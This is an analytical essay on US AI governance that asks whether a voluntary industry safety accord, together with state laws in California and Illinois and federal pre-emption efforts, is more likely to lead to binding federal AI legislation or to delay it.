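In the United States, the threat of legislation behind developers' voluntary promises has come largely from the states. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen months later, in September 2025, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and follow them.

Developers disagreed about how California should treat their existing commitments. Anthropic endorsed the bill as a way to turn voluntary safety practices into law, arguing that competition might otherwise lead developers to cut back on them. In August 2025, OpenAI suggested to Governor Newsom that California treat a developer as meeting state requirements if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

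California's law made one voluntary promise binding, but companies could still drop the others. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Opponents of state regulation have tried several times to override it. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders considered adding an override to the annual defence bill later that year but gave up. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws and called for a federal law to override them. A president can't repeal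 a state law by executive order, though, and Illinois and California adopted new AI laws in 2026.

Companies' support for a federal law may depend on whether state laws survive. Suppose state laws cost a developer 30 units a year, the voluntary accord costs it 5, and a federal law replacing both would cost 20. While the state laws remain, the developer pays 35 and would prefer the federal law. If Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them, the developer pays only 5 and has reason to oppose a federal law that would raise its costs to 20.

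Supporters of federal regulation should therefore be wary of overriding state laws now and leaving companies' duties for later. Companies dislike having 50 different sets of rules, so they would support a national law that imposed duties but replaced the state rules. Overriding state laws without imposing duties would remove companies' main reason to keep their promises or accept a law.

OpenAI called for compulsory testing by a federal agency in June 2026, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Under the pre-emption model, firms restrain themselves to avoid a law, so they wouldn't be expected to ask for one. They may be doing so because they face the threat of state laws, want to bind their competitors or, as the FTC's chairman suspects, want to keep smaller ones out. A company can also call for federal law in general while opposing every bill that would burden it heavily, so its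 position on a specific bill with penalties is better evidence of what it wants.

### Turning the accord into law

In a sentence that National Law Review singles out, the accord's signatories accept that it could eventually be sensible to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". This commitment is weak because it includes no date or criteria for when codification would become necessary. But companies that have signed the accord will find it harder to argue that the steps are unworkable.

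Congress could require the controls, outside assessments and board committees that the accord describes. According to National Law Review, regulators could then set minimum standards for auditors' independence, testing methods, reporting, confidentiality and fixing problems. It argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests might stay relevant longer than a law specifying how companies must build a model. This is probably right, although "effective" is hard to enforce until somebody defines it. The minimum standards due in January 2027 could provide a first definition, but companies would then have helped to define their own legal duties.

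"These steps" also leave out the strictest option. None of the accord's four layers lets the government stop a release, whereas the American AI Security Act would let it delay one. The accord could therefore lead to a law that codifies it and still prevent a stricter one, because Congress might decide that it had dealt with the problem and never return to government testing.

A Democrat and a Republican introduced the American AI Security Act six weeks after the accord, so the accord did not end demand for stricter rules in either party. It may still have reduced that demand, since other members of Congress could have decided that a bill was no longer urgent and had no reason to say so. We can learn little about the accord's effect from the state laws of 2026, because Illinois and California adopted them before the companies signed the accord.

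Weak voluntary agreements also have a less suspicious explanation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes a case in which a government offers firms publicity and modest help because political opposition has made a pollution tax impossible. A weak agreement is then better than nothing and doesn't displace a stronger rule. The accord would fit this account if Congress could not have passed a testing law in 2026. The administration's dislike of regulation supports that view, but lawyers who follow Congress see support in both parties for compulsory rules. The accord may have been the best available option in September, but it could still become an obstacle in 2027 if a majority for a law forms and members of Congress then say that the companies already have it under control.

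Even so, the accord could make a later law quicker to apply. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. If the companies keep to that timetable, there will be a year of experience before the Illinois requirement begins, including disputes about how much access an auditor needs. Congress could then adopt what had worked, but unless the results are published, only the companies and their auditors would know what that was.

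### Signs to look for

Several events in 2027 could show whether the accord is leading to a law or delaying one.

| Event | Sign that the accord is preparing a law | Sign that it is delaying one |
|---|---|---|
| Congress considers an audit bill | The bill copies the accord's audits and adds penalties and a test of independence | The bill exempts companies that signed the accord |
| A testing bill fails | Members object to its details and draft another | Members cite the accord as the reason no law is needed |
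| Congress considers a federal override | The override comes with duties for developers | The override comes alone, or the duties are voluntary |
| The accord's minimum standards appear | An agency publishes them and proposes to make them binding | The standards stay private |
| A company misses a deadline | Officials respond with a proposed rule | Officials extend the deadline |
| A developer lobbies on a bill | It supports specific penalties that would apply to itself | It supports "federal rules" but opposes each bill |

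The government could also make audits a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. This would give the accord some force without a new law, because a company that refused would lose federal business. But the condition would not affect a developer that doesn't need federal contracts, and a later president could drop it.

A bill's failure is weak evidence that voluntary rules delay law, since most bills in Congress fail for ordinary reasons. Any bill that has not passed expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, including the American AI Security Act, which its sponsors introduced less than two months before that date. A better test is whether the sponsors introduce it again, whether they gain or lose co-sponsors, and whether members who decline to join them mention the accord.
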